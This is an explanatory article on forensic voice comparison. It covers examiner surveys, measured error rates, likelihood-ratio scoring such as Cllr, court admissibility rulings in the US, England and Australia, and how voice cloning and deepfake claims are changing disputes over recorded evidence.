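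Half of those 44 agencies reported identifications or exclusions. In the survey by Gold and French, who collected answers from 39 laboratories and individual examiners in 23 countries, hardly anybody did. The figures below add up to slightly more than 100% for 2017 because a couple of respondents used more than one framework:

| Way of reporting | Survey published in 2011 | Data from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
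| Identification or exclusion | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| Posterior probability | 40% | 23.7% |
| UK framework | 31.4% | 13.2% |
| Support statement | 0% | 23.7% |
| Verbal LR | 11.4% | 26.3% |
| Numerical LR | 8.6% | 13.2% |

Gold and French found their respondents mainly through professional associations and a network of European forensic laboratories, whose members are more likely to have followed the debate about likelihood ratios. This probably explains much of the contrast with the police agencies. The trend since 2011 is also uncertain, because the later survey covered many more countries and more than twice as many government laboratories. Still, the growth in the use of likelihood ratios and support statements is large and fits the British examiners' change of policy.

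Professional guidance has also moved toward LRs, at least in Europe. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended them for forensic reports in general in 2015, and supported a separate guideline that applies them to automatic speaker recognition. But according to its 2022 manual for listening and acoustic analysis, no scale of conclusions is used universally. OSAC's guide lists the various methods and frameworks without recommending any. The guide is only a proposed standard, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists it as awaiting further development.

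In China, standards from the Ministry of Public Security (2017) and the Ministry of Justice (2021) combine listening with comparison of spectrograms. The police standard also sets quantitative requirements for the syllables and formants that examiners compare. It allows five conclusions, which are "same speaker", exclusion, a weaker version of each, and "inconclusive". Chinese researchers have criticised this approach and developed their own LR methods. Yang and colleagues quote the forensic laboratories of the Indian state of Maharashtra, which still call the characteristics of a voice "akin to a fingerprint".

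In the summary of a talk on automatic speaker recognition, Ramos sees growing consensus around likelihood ratios, calibration and validation, and connects it with ISO 21043, a new international standard for forensic science. The most detailed figures on everyday practice are older and less encouraging. In Gold and French's survey, 41.2% of respondents used an automatic system, up from 17% in 2011. All 14 of these users combined it with human analysis, but six did not calibrate their systems. Six of the 14 did not test their systems under conditions like those of the case, and another three did so only sometimes.

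Only 36.4% of respondents had a procedure to shield examiners from information that might bias them, such as a suspect's previous convictions. The order in which examiners listen to the recordings can also bias them. The known recording is usually longer and clearer, so an examiner who starts with it may then "hear" its features in a noisy phone call. About 56% of respondents started with the disputed recording, and 12% with the known one. Most had a colleague check their conclusions, but only 16% of those examiners said the colleague did a separate comparison.

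## How often is voice comparison wrong?

Published error rates for voice comparison vary widely, ranging from 0.5% to 29% in one large experiment, depending on the task. Some tests were much harder than others, and in some, examiners could decline to answer. An error rate is therefore of little use to a court unless it comes from comparisons similar to the one in the case.

### Picking a speaker by spectrogram

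Other researchers could not repeat the 99.65% success rate that Kersta reported for his students. The Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research*, which covers a project that began in 1968, cites two teams with much higher error rates. Oscar Tosi, a speech scientist, analysed trials in which nine people trained by Kersta tried to pick one speaker out of 50. They were wrong in about 6% of trials, with individual error rates from 0 to 14%.

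Kersta's test always included the right speaker among the candidates, so it couldn't show how often people find a match when there is none. *Selected Topics in Forensic Voice Identification* (Koenig, 1993) describes an experiment in which ten people listened to recordings of their colleagues and recognised nearly all of them. The recordings also included a man whom seven of the listeners hardly knew. Five of those seven named him as one of their colleagues, and four of the five were experienced phoneticians with doctorates.

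Tosi's next experiment, for the Michigan police, included trials of this kind. He recorded 250 male students saying nine common words, either alone or in sentences. Twenty-nine people, whom he had trained for about a month, then compared spectrograms of an unknown speaker with those of 10, 20 or 40 known ones, spending about 15 minutes on each trial. They could not listen to the recordings and had to give an answer every time. In the "open" trials, they didn't know whether the right speaker was among the candidates. Nine individuals or small groups did each of the 486 kinds of task with four sets of spectrograms, in two rounds, which makes 34,992 trials, although Yang and colleagues give the total as 34,996.

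These are some of the results from the first round:

| Type of trial | Wrong speaker chosen | Right speaker missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set, isolated words, same recording session | 0.51% | Not possible | 0.51% |
| Open set, different sessions, same sentences | 4.22% | 10.13% | 14.35% |
| Open set, different sessions, different sentences | 6.43% | 11.83% | 18.26% |
| Open set, different sessions, different sentences, right speaker present | 5.35% | 23.66% | 29.01% |

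In the easiest trials, which resembled Kersta's, examiners did about as well as his students. The open trials with recordings from different sessions were closer to police work. For trials like these, Yang and colleagues quote rates of about 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations from a 1972 article by Tosi and colleagues.

The 11.83% rate of false eliminations in open trials understates how often examiners missed the right speaker, because it also counts trials in which he was absent. He must have been present in half of the open trials, since 11.83 is exactly half of 23.66. Examiners missed him in 23.66% of the trials that included him, and wrongly picked somebody in about 7.5% of those that didn't (2 × 6.43 − 5.35).

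These rates are hard to apply to a case with one suspect. An innocent man in Tosi's experiment shared the risk of a false identification with the other candidates, which made his own risk smaller. An examiner with only one suspect has no other candidates who might match better. The police may also have arrested the suspect because he sounds like the caller.

### Declining the hard cases

Tosi's examiners also rated their confidence after each decision, and they marked about 60% of their wrong answers as uncertain. The researchers estimated that if examiners had been free to decline, they would have answered 74% of the trials, and false identifications would have fallen to about 2% and false eliminations to about 5%.

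These seem to be percentages of all trials, including those without an answer, because 40% of 6 and 40% of 13 are roughly 2 and 5. So in 100 trials, examiners would have given 74 answers and got seven wrong, an error rate of 9.5% per answer. When they had to answer every time, they got 19 out of 100 wrong. Declining to answer when uncertain would have halved the error rate without improving their ability to match spectrograms. It would also have removed about 14 correct answers, since only 12 of the 26 uncertain answers were wrong.

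FBI examiners declined to reach a decision much more often. Yang and colleagues cite Koenig's 1986 survey of 2,000 FBI voice comparisons, in which examiners decided only 696 (34.8%). The reported error rates were 0.31% for false identifications and 0.53% for false eliminations.

Those percentages fit one error in 318 identifications and two errors in 378 eliminations, which add up to the 696 decisions. If so, the survey found only three errors, and one more wrong identification would have doubled the false identification rate. The 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance, run from about 0.01% to 1.7% for false identifications and from about 0.06% to 1.9% for false eliminations.

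A low error rate of this kind may be accurate for the recordings that examiners are willing to judge, but it does not support a conclusion about a recording that the FBI's examiners would have declined to judge.

### Knowing the truth in real cases

Researchers know who spoke in an experiment because they made the recordings, but in a criminal case they depend on later evidence, such as a confession. The Michigan police also examined 673 voices in real investigations. They identified 105, eliminated 172 and reached no opinion on the other 396. In 30 cases, a person they had identified later confessed or made an admission that fitted the identification. The police found no evidence that they had identified the wrong person, but they often couldn't learn how a case had ended.

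This way of checking misses errors. If an examiner wrongly eliminates the real caller, the police may stop investigating that person and never get the confession that would reveal the mistake. A wrong identification can also help to convict somebody, and the conviction then seems to confirm it. If the truth came out in only a fifth of the FBI's decided cases, and errors were equally common in the rest, the three known errors would imply a total of about 15, or 2.2% of the decisions.

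Despite his survey, Koenig, who worked for the FBI, wrote in 1993 that the error rate under most investigative conditions was "unknown", and he gave this as a reason why the FBI did not testify about such comparisons. He also mentions a threat case in Los Angeles in which three certified examiners identified the suspect with high confidence and two others eliminated the same suspect, so at least two of the five must have been wrong.

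### Testing under the conditions of a case

To avoid relying on confessions, examiners can test their method on recordings of known speakers that resemble the recordings in the case. If the case involves a noisy phone call and a police interview, they need phone calls and interviews from many people in the relevant population, with similar noise and echoes. They then compare pairs of recordings, some from one speaker and some from two, and check the likelihood ratios. If the recordings contain only human speech, a good result doesn't show how well the method would work on a voice clone.

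Enzinger and Morrison (2017), in *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach to forensic voice*, argue that voice comparison should be tested anew in every case, because populations, speaking styles and recording conditions vary so much that the results for one case may be a poor guide to another.

Simply counting wrong answers would waste information here, because a likelihood ratio of 2 for the wrong hypothesis does much less harm than one of 2,000. The usual measure is therefore the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which gives each pair a penalty that depends on its likelihood ratio:

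Cllr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

Here is an invented test with only four pairs:

| Pair | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 100 | log₂(1.01) = 0.014 |
| Same speaker | 3 | log₂(1.33) = 0.415 |
| Different speakers | 1/50 | log₂(1.02) = 0.029 |
| Different speakers | 7 | log₂(8) = 3.000 |

The average penalty is 0.215 for the same-speaker pairs and 1.514 for the different-speaker pairs, so Cllr is half of their sum, or 0.86. Almost all of this comes from the last pair, whose likelihood ratio of 7 supports the same-speaker hypothesis even though the speakers are different. Cllr would have been 0.16 if that ratio had been 1/7, and 2.48 if it had been 700.

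A system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way. Its penalty is log₂(2) = 1 for every pair, so its Cllr is 1. A Cllr above 1 means the likelihood ratios are misleading enough to be worse than no evidence. Even a system that separates speakers well can have a Cllr above 1. If software made all its likelihood ratios 1,000 times too large, it would still rank the pairs in the same order and have the same equal error rate, but its Cllr would be much worse.

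Cllr isn't an error rate, but one can work out roughly what it implies. Suppose that a system is wrong about a proportion e of the pairs, and that it always gives the likelihood ratio this justifies, (1 − e)/e in one direction or the other. Then:

Cllr = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The formula assumes that a system that is wrong 10% of the time always gives a likelihood ratio of 9 or 1/9, which makes its Cllr 0.47. Most systems give ratios of varying strength. If they are well calibrated, the formula gives only their minimum error rate for a given Cllr, because many of their errors come from ratios close to 1.

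### The tax calls in New South Wales

In a 2012 trial in New South Wales, Australia, prosecutors accused a defendant of filing fraudulent tax returns through an automated phone line. Their voice expert compared the calls with a police interview by listening and by looking at spectrograms. She heard the same unusual "o" in both, close to "oi", in words such as "no". The pitch was also similar, at a little over 200 hertz. She concluded that the speech offered "substantial support" to any other evidence that the defendant had made the calls, but she presented no test of her method.

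Morrison testified for the defence. He and Enzinger later tested how well the vowel and the pitch could distinguish speakers under similar conditions. They took recordings of 136 Australian women from a database, simulated the effects of the phone network and the echoes of an interview room, and added noise from the real recordings. For each "no", they measured the average pitch and the movement of the second formant, which depends largely on how far forward the tongue is. They built their systems with recordings of 83 of the women and tested the systems on the other 53, making 86 same-speaker and 4,628 different-speaker comparisons.

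| System | Cllr | Minimum error rate if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Second formant and pitch | 0.834 | 26% |
| Automatic speaker recognition | 0.401 | 8% |
| Both combined | 0.360 | 7% |

The vowel and the pitch were weak evidence in this test, and measuring them took a lot of work because somebody had to mark the beginning and end of 8,025 vowels by hand. Adding them to the automatic system improved it slightly, but so did giving it recordings of another 106 women, which took hardly any work.

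The test was somewhat unfair to the prosecution's expert. The calls in the case contained 15 instances of "no", compared with three in the typical test recording, and the interview contained 107, compared with 36. More examples would probably have improved the result. She had also considered voice quality, which the statistical system had not. So the test doesn't show how often she would have been wrong. But it gives good reason to doubt that those two features could have justified "substantial support", and she had no results of her own to counter it.

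### Would a judge do better by listening?

A judge might find it simpler to listen to the recordings than to rely on software. Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, using recordings that imitated another real case. One recording in each pair sounded like a phone call with people talking in the background, and the other like an interview in an echoing room. All the speakers were Australian men, and each recording lasted about 15 seconds.

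The listeners were members of the public with university degrees. They heard 61 pairs of recordings, 31 of them from the same speaker. For each pair, they stated how many times more likely the properties of the voices were if the speaker was the same than if the speakers were different, or the reverse. An automatic system judged the same pairs and had a Cllr of 0.42.

| Listeners | Number | Cllr of 1 or worse |
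|---|---|---|
| Australian English speakers | 53 | 30 |
| North American English speakers | 61 | 33 |
| Spanish speakers | 55 | 41 |

None of the 169 listeners matched the system, and the best had a Cllr of 0.51. The system judged 87% of the pairs correctly, and every listener judged fewer correctly. Most of the Australians did worse than they had expected. More than 90% of all listeners leaned more towards "different speakers" than the system did, perhaps because the two kinds of recording sounded so unlike each other.

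A listener who is usually right can still have a Cllr of 1 or worse. Someone who answered "100 times more likely" for every pair and was right 85% of the time would have a Cllr of 1.01, because Cllr heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Several listeners did use the same number repeatedly. One who almost always wrote 100 had a Cllr of 2.29, which would correspond to being wrong about a third of the time. A reviewer suggested calibrating the listeners' answers to make the comparison fairer. Basu and colleagues replied that nobody calibrates judges either, which is a reasonable answer if the question is what happens in court.

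In another experiment, 57 new North American listeners heard the recordings and also saw the system's likelihood ratios. They did much better than those who only listened, but their best (lowest) Cllr was 0.43, so by that measure nobody improved on the system by adding their own judgment. One person classified slightly more pairs correctly than the system, at 89%.

Several of the researchers work at the laboratory that developed the system, and one of them, Morrison, also runs a forensic consultancy. They published the recordings, so others can repeat the test. The researchers calibrated the system on recordings from the same conditions, which gave it an advantage, although they left each pair's speakers out of the calibration for that pair. The system was wrong about roughly eight of the 61 pairs, and with so few pairs, its true error rate could be from about 6% to 24%.

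Basu and colleagues think it reasonable to expect software to beat listeners under other conditions too. Older studies mostly support this expectation, though it conflicts slightly with Morrison's argument for testing case by case. The result for untrained listeners doesn't show how software compares with trained examiners. Basu and colleagues cite two studies in which examiners who combined listening with acoustic measurement did as well as an automatic system or better. Those studies used older software and came from a series of tests in which most participants judged only 15 pairs. Basu and colleagues also planned to test groups of twelve, since jurors can discuss what they have heard.

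### Why benchmark results look so much better

Developers of speaker recognition often report far lower error rates. On VoxCeleb1-O, a standard set of pairs from YouTube videos of celebrities, the ECAPA-TDNN system had an equal error rate of 0.87% in 2020. By 2024, the WavLM–ECAPA system had reached 0.39%. Basu's system also compares embeddings from a neural network, but it was wrong on 13% of its pairs.

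Much of the gap probably comes from the recordings. Basu's system had a Cllr of 0.21 in an earlier test with longer recordings from the same collection, half of what it had with 15 seconds each of the phone call and the interview. The earlier test used 46 seconds of the call and about two minutes of the interview. Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which software made substantially more errors when the two recordings differed in speaking style, such as reading aloud and conversation. A ransom call and a police interview often differ in style as well as sound quality.

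The error rate also depends on which speakers are compared. Suppose half of the different-speaker pairs in a benchmark compare a man with a woman, and the system never confuses them. The rate of false matches between people of the same sex would then be twice the overall rate. In a real case, the alternative speaker usually has the same sex and accent as the suspect, so the easy pairs are irrelevant. Averages also hide differences between individuals, and some people have been hard to recognise with several generations of software.

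Researchers find the equal error rate by choosing the threshold after they have seen the scores and the right answers, but an examiner has to choose one before knowing who spoke. If noise lowers the scores in a case, a threshold set on clean benchmark recordings will reject too many true matches. The equal error rate also can't show whether a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is too high or too low.

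## Why have courts disagreed about voice evidence?

Courts had to rule on voice comparison long before anyone tested it under the conditions of a real case. Morrison and Thompson cite a count of published US rulings from 1967 to 1999, in which judges admitted the evidence 22 times and excluded it 15 times. The count omits trials in which nobody objected. Most of this evidence came from comparing spectrograms. The judges disagreed partly about the science and partly about whether to exclude a method that scientists doubt or let the jury hear the doubts and decide how much weight the evidence deserves.

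### The spectrogram cases

For most of the 20th century, US courts commonly used a test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case in which a federal appeals court in Washington excluded evidence from an early lie detector. Under Frye, a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field. Judges only have to decide whether the relevant scientists think the method is sound, not whether it actually is.

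*People v. King* (1968) arose from the 1965 Watts riots in Los Angeles. A young man with his back to a television camera had talked about setting fires. Kersta, the promoter of the "voiceprint", testified that the voice was Edward King's, and the jury convicted King of arson. A California appeals court reversed the conviction because the method depended on Kersta's subjective judgment and scientists had not generally accepted it.

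By the time of *United States v. Addison* (1974), a case about the shooting of a police officer, prosecutors could also point to Tosi's large experiment. The appeals court that had decided *Frye* still found scientists too divided to allow the voice evidence. It worried that jurors would treat scientific-looking evidence as infallible, so cross-examination might not correct a mistake. It upheld the convictions anyway, because the other evidence was so strong that admitting the voice evidence had made no difference.

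A year later, in *United States v. Baller*, another federal appeals court came to the opposite conclusion in a case about a telephoned bomb threat. It thought judges should usually admit relevant scientific evidence and let the other side attack it, unless jurors were likely to overestimate its accuracy. Maine's highest court went further in *State v. Williams* (1978). It rejected general acceptance as a separate requirement and asked whether the testimony was relevant and would help the jury.

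| Case | Test | What the court did with doubts about the method |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. King* (1968) | General acceptance | Excluded the evidence |
| *United States v. Addison* (1974) | General acceptance | Ruled that the trial judge should have excluded it |
| *United States v. Baller* (1975) | Relevance, and the risk of misleading the jury | Left them to cross-examination |
| *State v. Williams* (1978) | Relevance and helpfulness | Left the jury to weigh them |

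Courts sometimes disagreed even when they applied the same test. In *Commonwealth v. Lykus* (1975), the highest court of Massachusetts applied Frye, as the court in Addison had, but admitted the spectrograms. It looked for acceptance among people who would be familiar with the technique's use, most of whom believed in it. Almost any technique would pass if only its practitioners' opinions counted. California's Supreme Court saw this problem in *People v. Kelly* (1976) and excluded the evidence, partly because the only witness to its general acceptance was a police examiner who had built his career on it.

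In *United States v. Williams* (1978), a federal case easily confused with the one in Maine, the appeals court in New York admitted the spectrograms after considering their error rate and the standards that examiners followed. The court cited false identification rates of 6.3%, or 2.4% without the doubtful answers. The court was right to consider an error rate, but these figures came from Tosi's experiment, which provided little evidence about cases with a single suspect.

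The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its 1979 report, the council found so much technical uncertainty that it urged great caution in forensic use. However, it took no position on using the method in court, and recommended that any testimony include a thorough explanation of the limitations. Judges could therefore cite the uncertainty to exclude the evidence, or admit it and rely on the explanation. The FBI stopped presenting spectrogram comparisons in court after the report, but one of its scientists told Morrison that it kept using them in investigations until 2011.

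### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Judges must now assess the method themselves, considering whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and whether standards control its use. General acceptance still counts, but it is neither required nor sufficient. Many states have adopted Daubert or something similar, while others, including New York, still use Frye.

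The underlying text is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert testimony. Since an amendment in 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the party offering an expert must convince the judge of four things, each by the standard of "more likely than not":

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The expert used reliable principles and methods.
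- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The committee that drafted the amendment explained that many courts had wrongly treated the expert's basis and application of the method as matters of weight. A federal judge today therefore can't follow Baller in leaving serious doubts about a voice comparison to cross-examination. But once the evidence meets all four conditions, the jury weighs any remaining doubts.

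Judges still disagreed for some years after *Daubert*. Alaska's highest court allowed spectrogram evidence in *State v. Coon* (1999), while a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion in *United States v. Bahena* (2000). Both courts limited their rulings to the case before them. In *United States v. Drones* (2000), a convicted man complained that his lawyer had not called a voice expert. The appeals court found the lawyer's choice reasonable because the law was uncertain and such an expert would have been easy to attack.

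The turning point was *United States v. Angleton* (2003). After a long hearing, a federal judge in Texas excluded a spectrogram comparison because scientists disputed its accuracy and its error rates were unknown and varied widely with the conditions. State courts in Louisiana, Vermont and Michigan, where the State Police had championed the method, later excluded it too. Writing in 2017, Morrison and Thompson knew of no reported case since *Angleton* in which spectrogram evidence had survived a Daubert challenge.

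Strict rules on expert evidence exclude weak evidence of guilt, but they also exclude equally weak evidence of innocence. They protected the defendant in King, but in Angleton the defence wanted to use the expert.

None of this settled how courts should treat automatic speaker recognition. In 2015, prosecutors in a New York terrorism case, *United States v. Ahmed*, offered testimony from an examiner who had combined software with listening and acoustic measurement. The judge held a full Daubert hearing, but a plea agreement ended the case before any ruling.

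### England and Australia

English judges traditionally asked whether an expert was qualified and whether the jury needed help. In *R v Robb* (1991), the Court of Appeal admitted the opinion of a phonetician who had only listened to the recordings, although most of his colleagues thought acoustic analysis was also necessary. In *R v O'Doherty* (2002), Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal agreed with those colleagues and ruled that prosecutors should not generally rely on listening alone, with exceptions such as a voice with rare characteristics. English courts have not adopted that restriction.

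Under practice directions in force since 2014, English criminal judges should check that expert evidence has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, considering factors such as the quality of the data and the margin of error. This formally brings England closer to the Daubert standard, but its practical effect depends largely on whether lawyers raise the issue.

In Australia, a New South Wales court admitted spectrogram comparison in *R v Gilmore* (1977). The Evidence Act of 1995 applies in federal courts, and several states have much the same law. It allows an opinion based wholly or substantially on "specialised knowledge" from training, study or experience. In *R v Tang* (2006), a case about comparing photographs, the New South Wales appeal court held that this wording does not include a separate requirement of reliability. A judge can still exclude prosecution evidence if the danger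 of unfair prejudice outweighs its value. The lack of a separate reliability requirement helps explain how the expert in the tax-calls trial could offer "substantial support" without having tested her method.

Australian courts have also accepted "ad hoc experts", people who become familiar with a recording by playing it many times. In *R v Leung and Wong* (1999), an interpreter who had worked on covert recordings was allowed to give evidence about whose voices they contained. Repeated listening may well help someone make out the words, but it doesn't show whether they have identified the speakers correctly.

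### Should judges insist on validation?

Morrison and Thompson want courts to apply Daubert with some rigour, and they regard testing as the main way to make voice comparison trustworthy enough to use. Their argument is roughly that a method's performance depends so much on the speakers and the recordings that a court can't judge from an expert's qualifications how well it works in a particular case. Cross-examination can reveal that a test wasn't done, but not what the result would have been. They therefore think the party offering the evidence should show how the examiner's whole procedure performed on recordings like those in the case.

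The usual objection is that this would exclude useful expertise. Gold and French's point about missing reference recordings applies here. If a threatening call lasts eight seconds and the caller speaks a regional dialect with few speakers, there may be no suitable reference recordings for a test, but a phonetician who knows the dialect could still notice that the suspect pronounces several vowels differently. Some of the most useful observations are also fairly simple. It would be odd to require a large experiment before an expert could explain the difference between a Glasgow and a London accent.

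Jurors can still compare the voices themselves when a court excludes the expert. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal judge in Puerto Rico excluded an expert because jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to listen to the witnesses in court and compare them with the recording. Morrison and Thompson think the judge's confidence in jurors was misplaced, and the later experiment in which software outperformed all 169 untrained listeners supports them. However, an opponent of compulsory validation could fairly use the same result to argue that an untested phonetician is better than none.

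That may be true of many phoneticians, but a court can't tell which ones without a test. The test doesn't need software or thousands of recordings. If a colleague gave an examiner 40 pairs of short, noisy calls with known speakers, and the examiner judged 36 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the examiner's accuracy would run from about 76% to 97%. A court would learn a lot more from that result, though it is crude, than from a list of degrees.

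Where even a small test is impossible, a judge can limit the testimony. In *United States v. Hines* (1999), a federal judge in Boston let a handwriting examiner point out similarities between documents but not say who had written them. A phonetician could explain the features of two accents without identifying the speaker. This seems better than admitting or excluding all the testimony, because a phonetician's knowledge of accents is much easier to check than a claim that two recordings come from one person.

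Voice cloning strengthens the case for testing. Under Daubert, expert testimony must also fit the issue in dispute. If the defendant says the call contained a clone of his voice, an examiner who has tested a method only on human speakers has not tested it on the question the court must answer.

### Witnesses who know the voice

Most voice identification in court doesn't involve an expert. A mother can testify that she recognised her son on the phone, and a police officer can identify a suspect on an intercepted call. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(5), a witness may identify a voice they have heard at any time in circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker, even if they first heard it after the crime.

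The standard for admitting voice evidence is low. The judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could conclude from the evidence that the voice belongs to the person named. Courts accept witnesses who know the speaker's voice because people recognise familiar voices every day, usually without being able to explain how, and the jury can't acquire the same familiarity during a trial. The other side can ask how well the witness knew the speaker and how clear the recording was.

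Identifying a speaker by ear can go wrong even with human voices. In *R v Flynn and St John* (2008), police officers who had heard the suspects speak only briefly claimed to recognise them on a poor-quality covert recording. The English Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, ruling that the trial judge should have excluded the officers' evidence.

Cloning creates a different problem for the rule, because a witness can now correctly recognize whose voice a recording sounds like and still be wrong about who spoke. When a mother says "that's my son", she is reporting that the voice sounds like his. Before cloning, a close resemblance had few other explanations, such as a brother or a skilled mimic. Now someone with a short recording of the son can produce a close imitation. In the voice-clone experiment described at the start, listeners usually judged a clone and the real speaker to be the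 same person, although none of them were listening to a relative.

The strength of the mother's identification depends on the alternative explanation for the call. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she says "that's my son" for 95% of genuine calls from him, 5% of calls from strangers using their own voices, and 80% of calls from clones of his voice. If the alternative is a stranger, her recognition has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. If the alternative is a clone, the ratio is only 95/80, or about 1.2, so her testimony barely helps to distinguish her son from a clone, however honest and confident she is.

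Abolishing the rule would be an overreaction, since in many cases nobody suggests that a clone was involved. When somebody has grounds to suggest it, the court should treat the witness's recognition as evidence of whose voice the recording resembles, and look for other evidence of who made the call. Phone records might help, or something in the conversation that only the real person could have known.

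### Three disputes in 2026

In September 2026, the Delhi High Court faced this problem in a dispute involving the property company BPTP. Thapliyal (2026), in *AI-Generated Voice Claim*, reported the court's order on 29 September, and Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026) gives the details. BPTP had a roughly 12-minute recording of what it alleged was an extortion call to its representative. The man accused of making the call denied that the conversation took place and told the court that the recording could be a clone of his voice.

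The judge sent the recording to the Central Forensic Science Laboratory without deciding who was right. He ordered the surrender of the original file and the device that had allegedly recorded it. The laboratory also had to determine the file's hash value, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Files with different hash values are not identical. The judge asked for a report within four weeks and listed the case for 2 November.

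Asking for the original device was sensible, because it may contain records that a copy lacks. But checks like this mainly help establish where the file came from. A matching hash value can show that a copy is identical to the original file, but not that the original contains human speech. Even if the phone did record an incoming call, the caller could have been using voice conversion. Somebody would still have had to hold a 12-minute conversation in the cloned voice, so call records and what was said could be as important as the sound.

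The name of a test can also cause confusion. In January 2026, a defence lawyer in another Delhi case told the court that the same laboratory needed to perform "voice spectrographic analysis" to verify disputed recordings, and the court ordered a forensic voice analysis, according to LatestLY's *Delhi court directs forensic voice analysis of victim in Unnao linked case* (2026). Even if comparing spectrograms worked, it would help identify the speaker, not show whether somebody had altered the file.

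The second dispute was a criminal trial in New Hampshire. Jaxen Cole, who performs motorcycle stunts on social media, had allegedly posted police body-camera video in which an officer's voice had been changed. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, the officer in the posted version congratulates Cole and says he enjoys his videos. The case was the first under a state law that took effect in 2025. Martin reports in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges* that a jury acquitted Cole of both felony charges in September 2026.

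The New Hampshire General Court's statute, *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly created, distributed or presented a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass or otherwise harm that person. Satire and parody are exempt. A jury could therefore be certain that a voice is synthetic and still have to acquit, so the acquittal doesn't mean that the jury thought this voice was genuine.

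Steven Kramer, tried earlier in the same county, admitted that he was behind the 2024 calls imitating President Biden and told jurors that he had meant them as a warning. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the jury acquitted him of all charges. Nobody needed an expert to establish that the voice was synthetic, because the dispute was about what Kramer had done and whether it was a crime.

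Florida judge Lauren Peffer was seeking a newspaper's endorsement during her 2024 election campaign when she mentioned a fake recording, supposedly of senior Florida judges. She later gave the newspaper a link to it. By October 2026, the state's Supreme Court had approved a 30-day suspension, according to Law360's *Fla. Judge Suspended For 30 Days Over Bogus Recording*. *Fla. Judge Faces Possible Suspension Over Bogus Recording* (Arnold, 2026) reported in March that a disciplinary panel had also recommended a $10,000 fine and a public reprimand.

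The fake recording in Peffer's case doesn't seem to have been very good. *Florida judge is accused of sharing 'objectively unrealistic' fake recording*, in ABA Journal, takes the description in its title from the case against her. In her reply to the charges, which Frisch quotes, Peffer admitted that she had not listened carefully when another lawyer forwarded the recording. She said that when she later listened without distraction, it was "immediately apparent" that the call was a deepfake. By then, she had been accused of sharing a fake, so she knew what to listen for. Still, her account resembles the Brno experiment, in which people failed to react to a clone that almost all of them could pick out afterwards.

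### When people call genuine recordings fake

Good fakes also give people an excuse to deny real evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". As the public learns more about voice cloning, people caught on tape can more believably deny that the voice is theirs. A lawyer interviewed in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026) said that the few reported deepfake disputes in Canada have mostly been criminal cases of this kind.

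In a lawsuit against Tesla over a fatal crash, the dead driver's family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of the company's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes and that they could not vouch for the recordings. In 2023, a California judge rejected this argument because it would have let any famous person avoid responsibility for recorded statements by pointing out that fakes exist.

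The judge's reasoning makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. An innocent person whose voice somebody has cloned will say that the recording is fake, but a guilty person has as much reason to say so. A bare denial therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the court's opinion. An alibi or a missing original file is stronger evidence, because we would expect to see it more often when a recording is fake.

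Courts can't ignore every such claim. Mach also describes a California case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, which a trial court dismissed in 2025 after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted fabricated evidence. The court became suspicious partly because the people in the videos spoke and moved their faces with so little expression, so an audible and visible artifact helped protect it. As the lawyer Emily Hazlett points out in the article, a successful deepfake is one that nobody detects, so the reported cases can't show how often courts are fooled.

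Existing rules on electronic evidence may not help much. The Canada Evidence Act presumes that an electronic record is sound if the system that stored it was working properly, but a phone can store a synthetic recording as faithfully as a real one. Another lawyer, Kelly Friedman, told Mach that many deepfakes could easily meet the Act's standard.

### Proposed US rules

The committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence has considered two changes. The first, proposed Rule 707, concerns machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. If Rule 702 would apply to a human expert who gave the same conclusion, the machine's output would have to meet that rule's standard of reliability. A party could no longer avoid scrutiny by submitting a printout from speaker recognition software without calling anyone to defend it. The output of simple scientific instruments would be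 exempt.

The committee drafted a second rule, an addition to Rule 901, for disputes over whether an ordinary recording is genuine, which Rule 707 wouldn't require anyone to prove. A party who alleges that a recording was fabricated with generative AI would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the party offering the recording would have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

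Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a recording is genuine, and that a reasonable juror could find it genuine. Under the present rule, the judge would normally let the jury decide. Under the draft, the judge would exclude the recording if the other side had produced real evidence of fabrication. If the other side merely claimed that "it could be AI", the judge would still normally let the jury decide.

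In August 2025, the judiciary published Rule 707 for public comment, with a deadline of 16 February 2026. The committee kept the deepfake rule in reserve, partly because courts had seen few deepfakes and already had ways to deal with forgeries. After the comment period, a proposal still needs approval from two judicial bodies above the committee and from the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it. Under the usual timetable, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The deepfake rule would come later because it needs its own comment period.

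The draft deepfake rule seems a reasonable way to discourage unsupported accusations, but its first step could be hard for someone whose voice really has been cloned. A person who never made a call has no original recording to produce, and may not be able to afford an expert. Judges could help by ordering early access to the device and the original file, as the court in Delhi did, before deciding whether the accusation has enough support.

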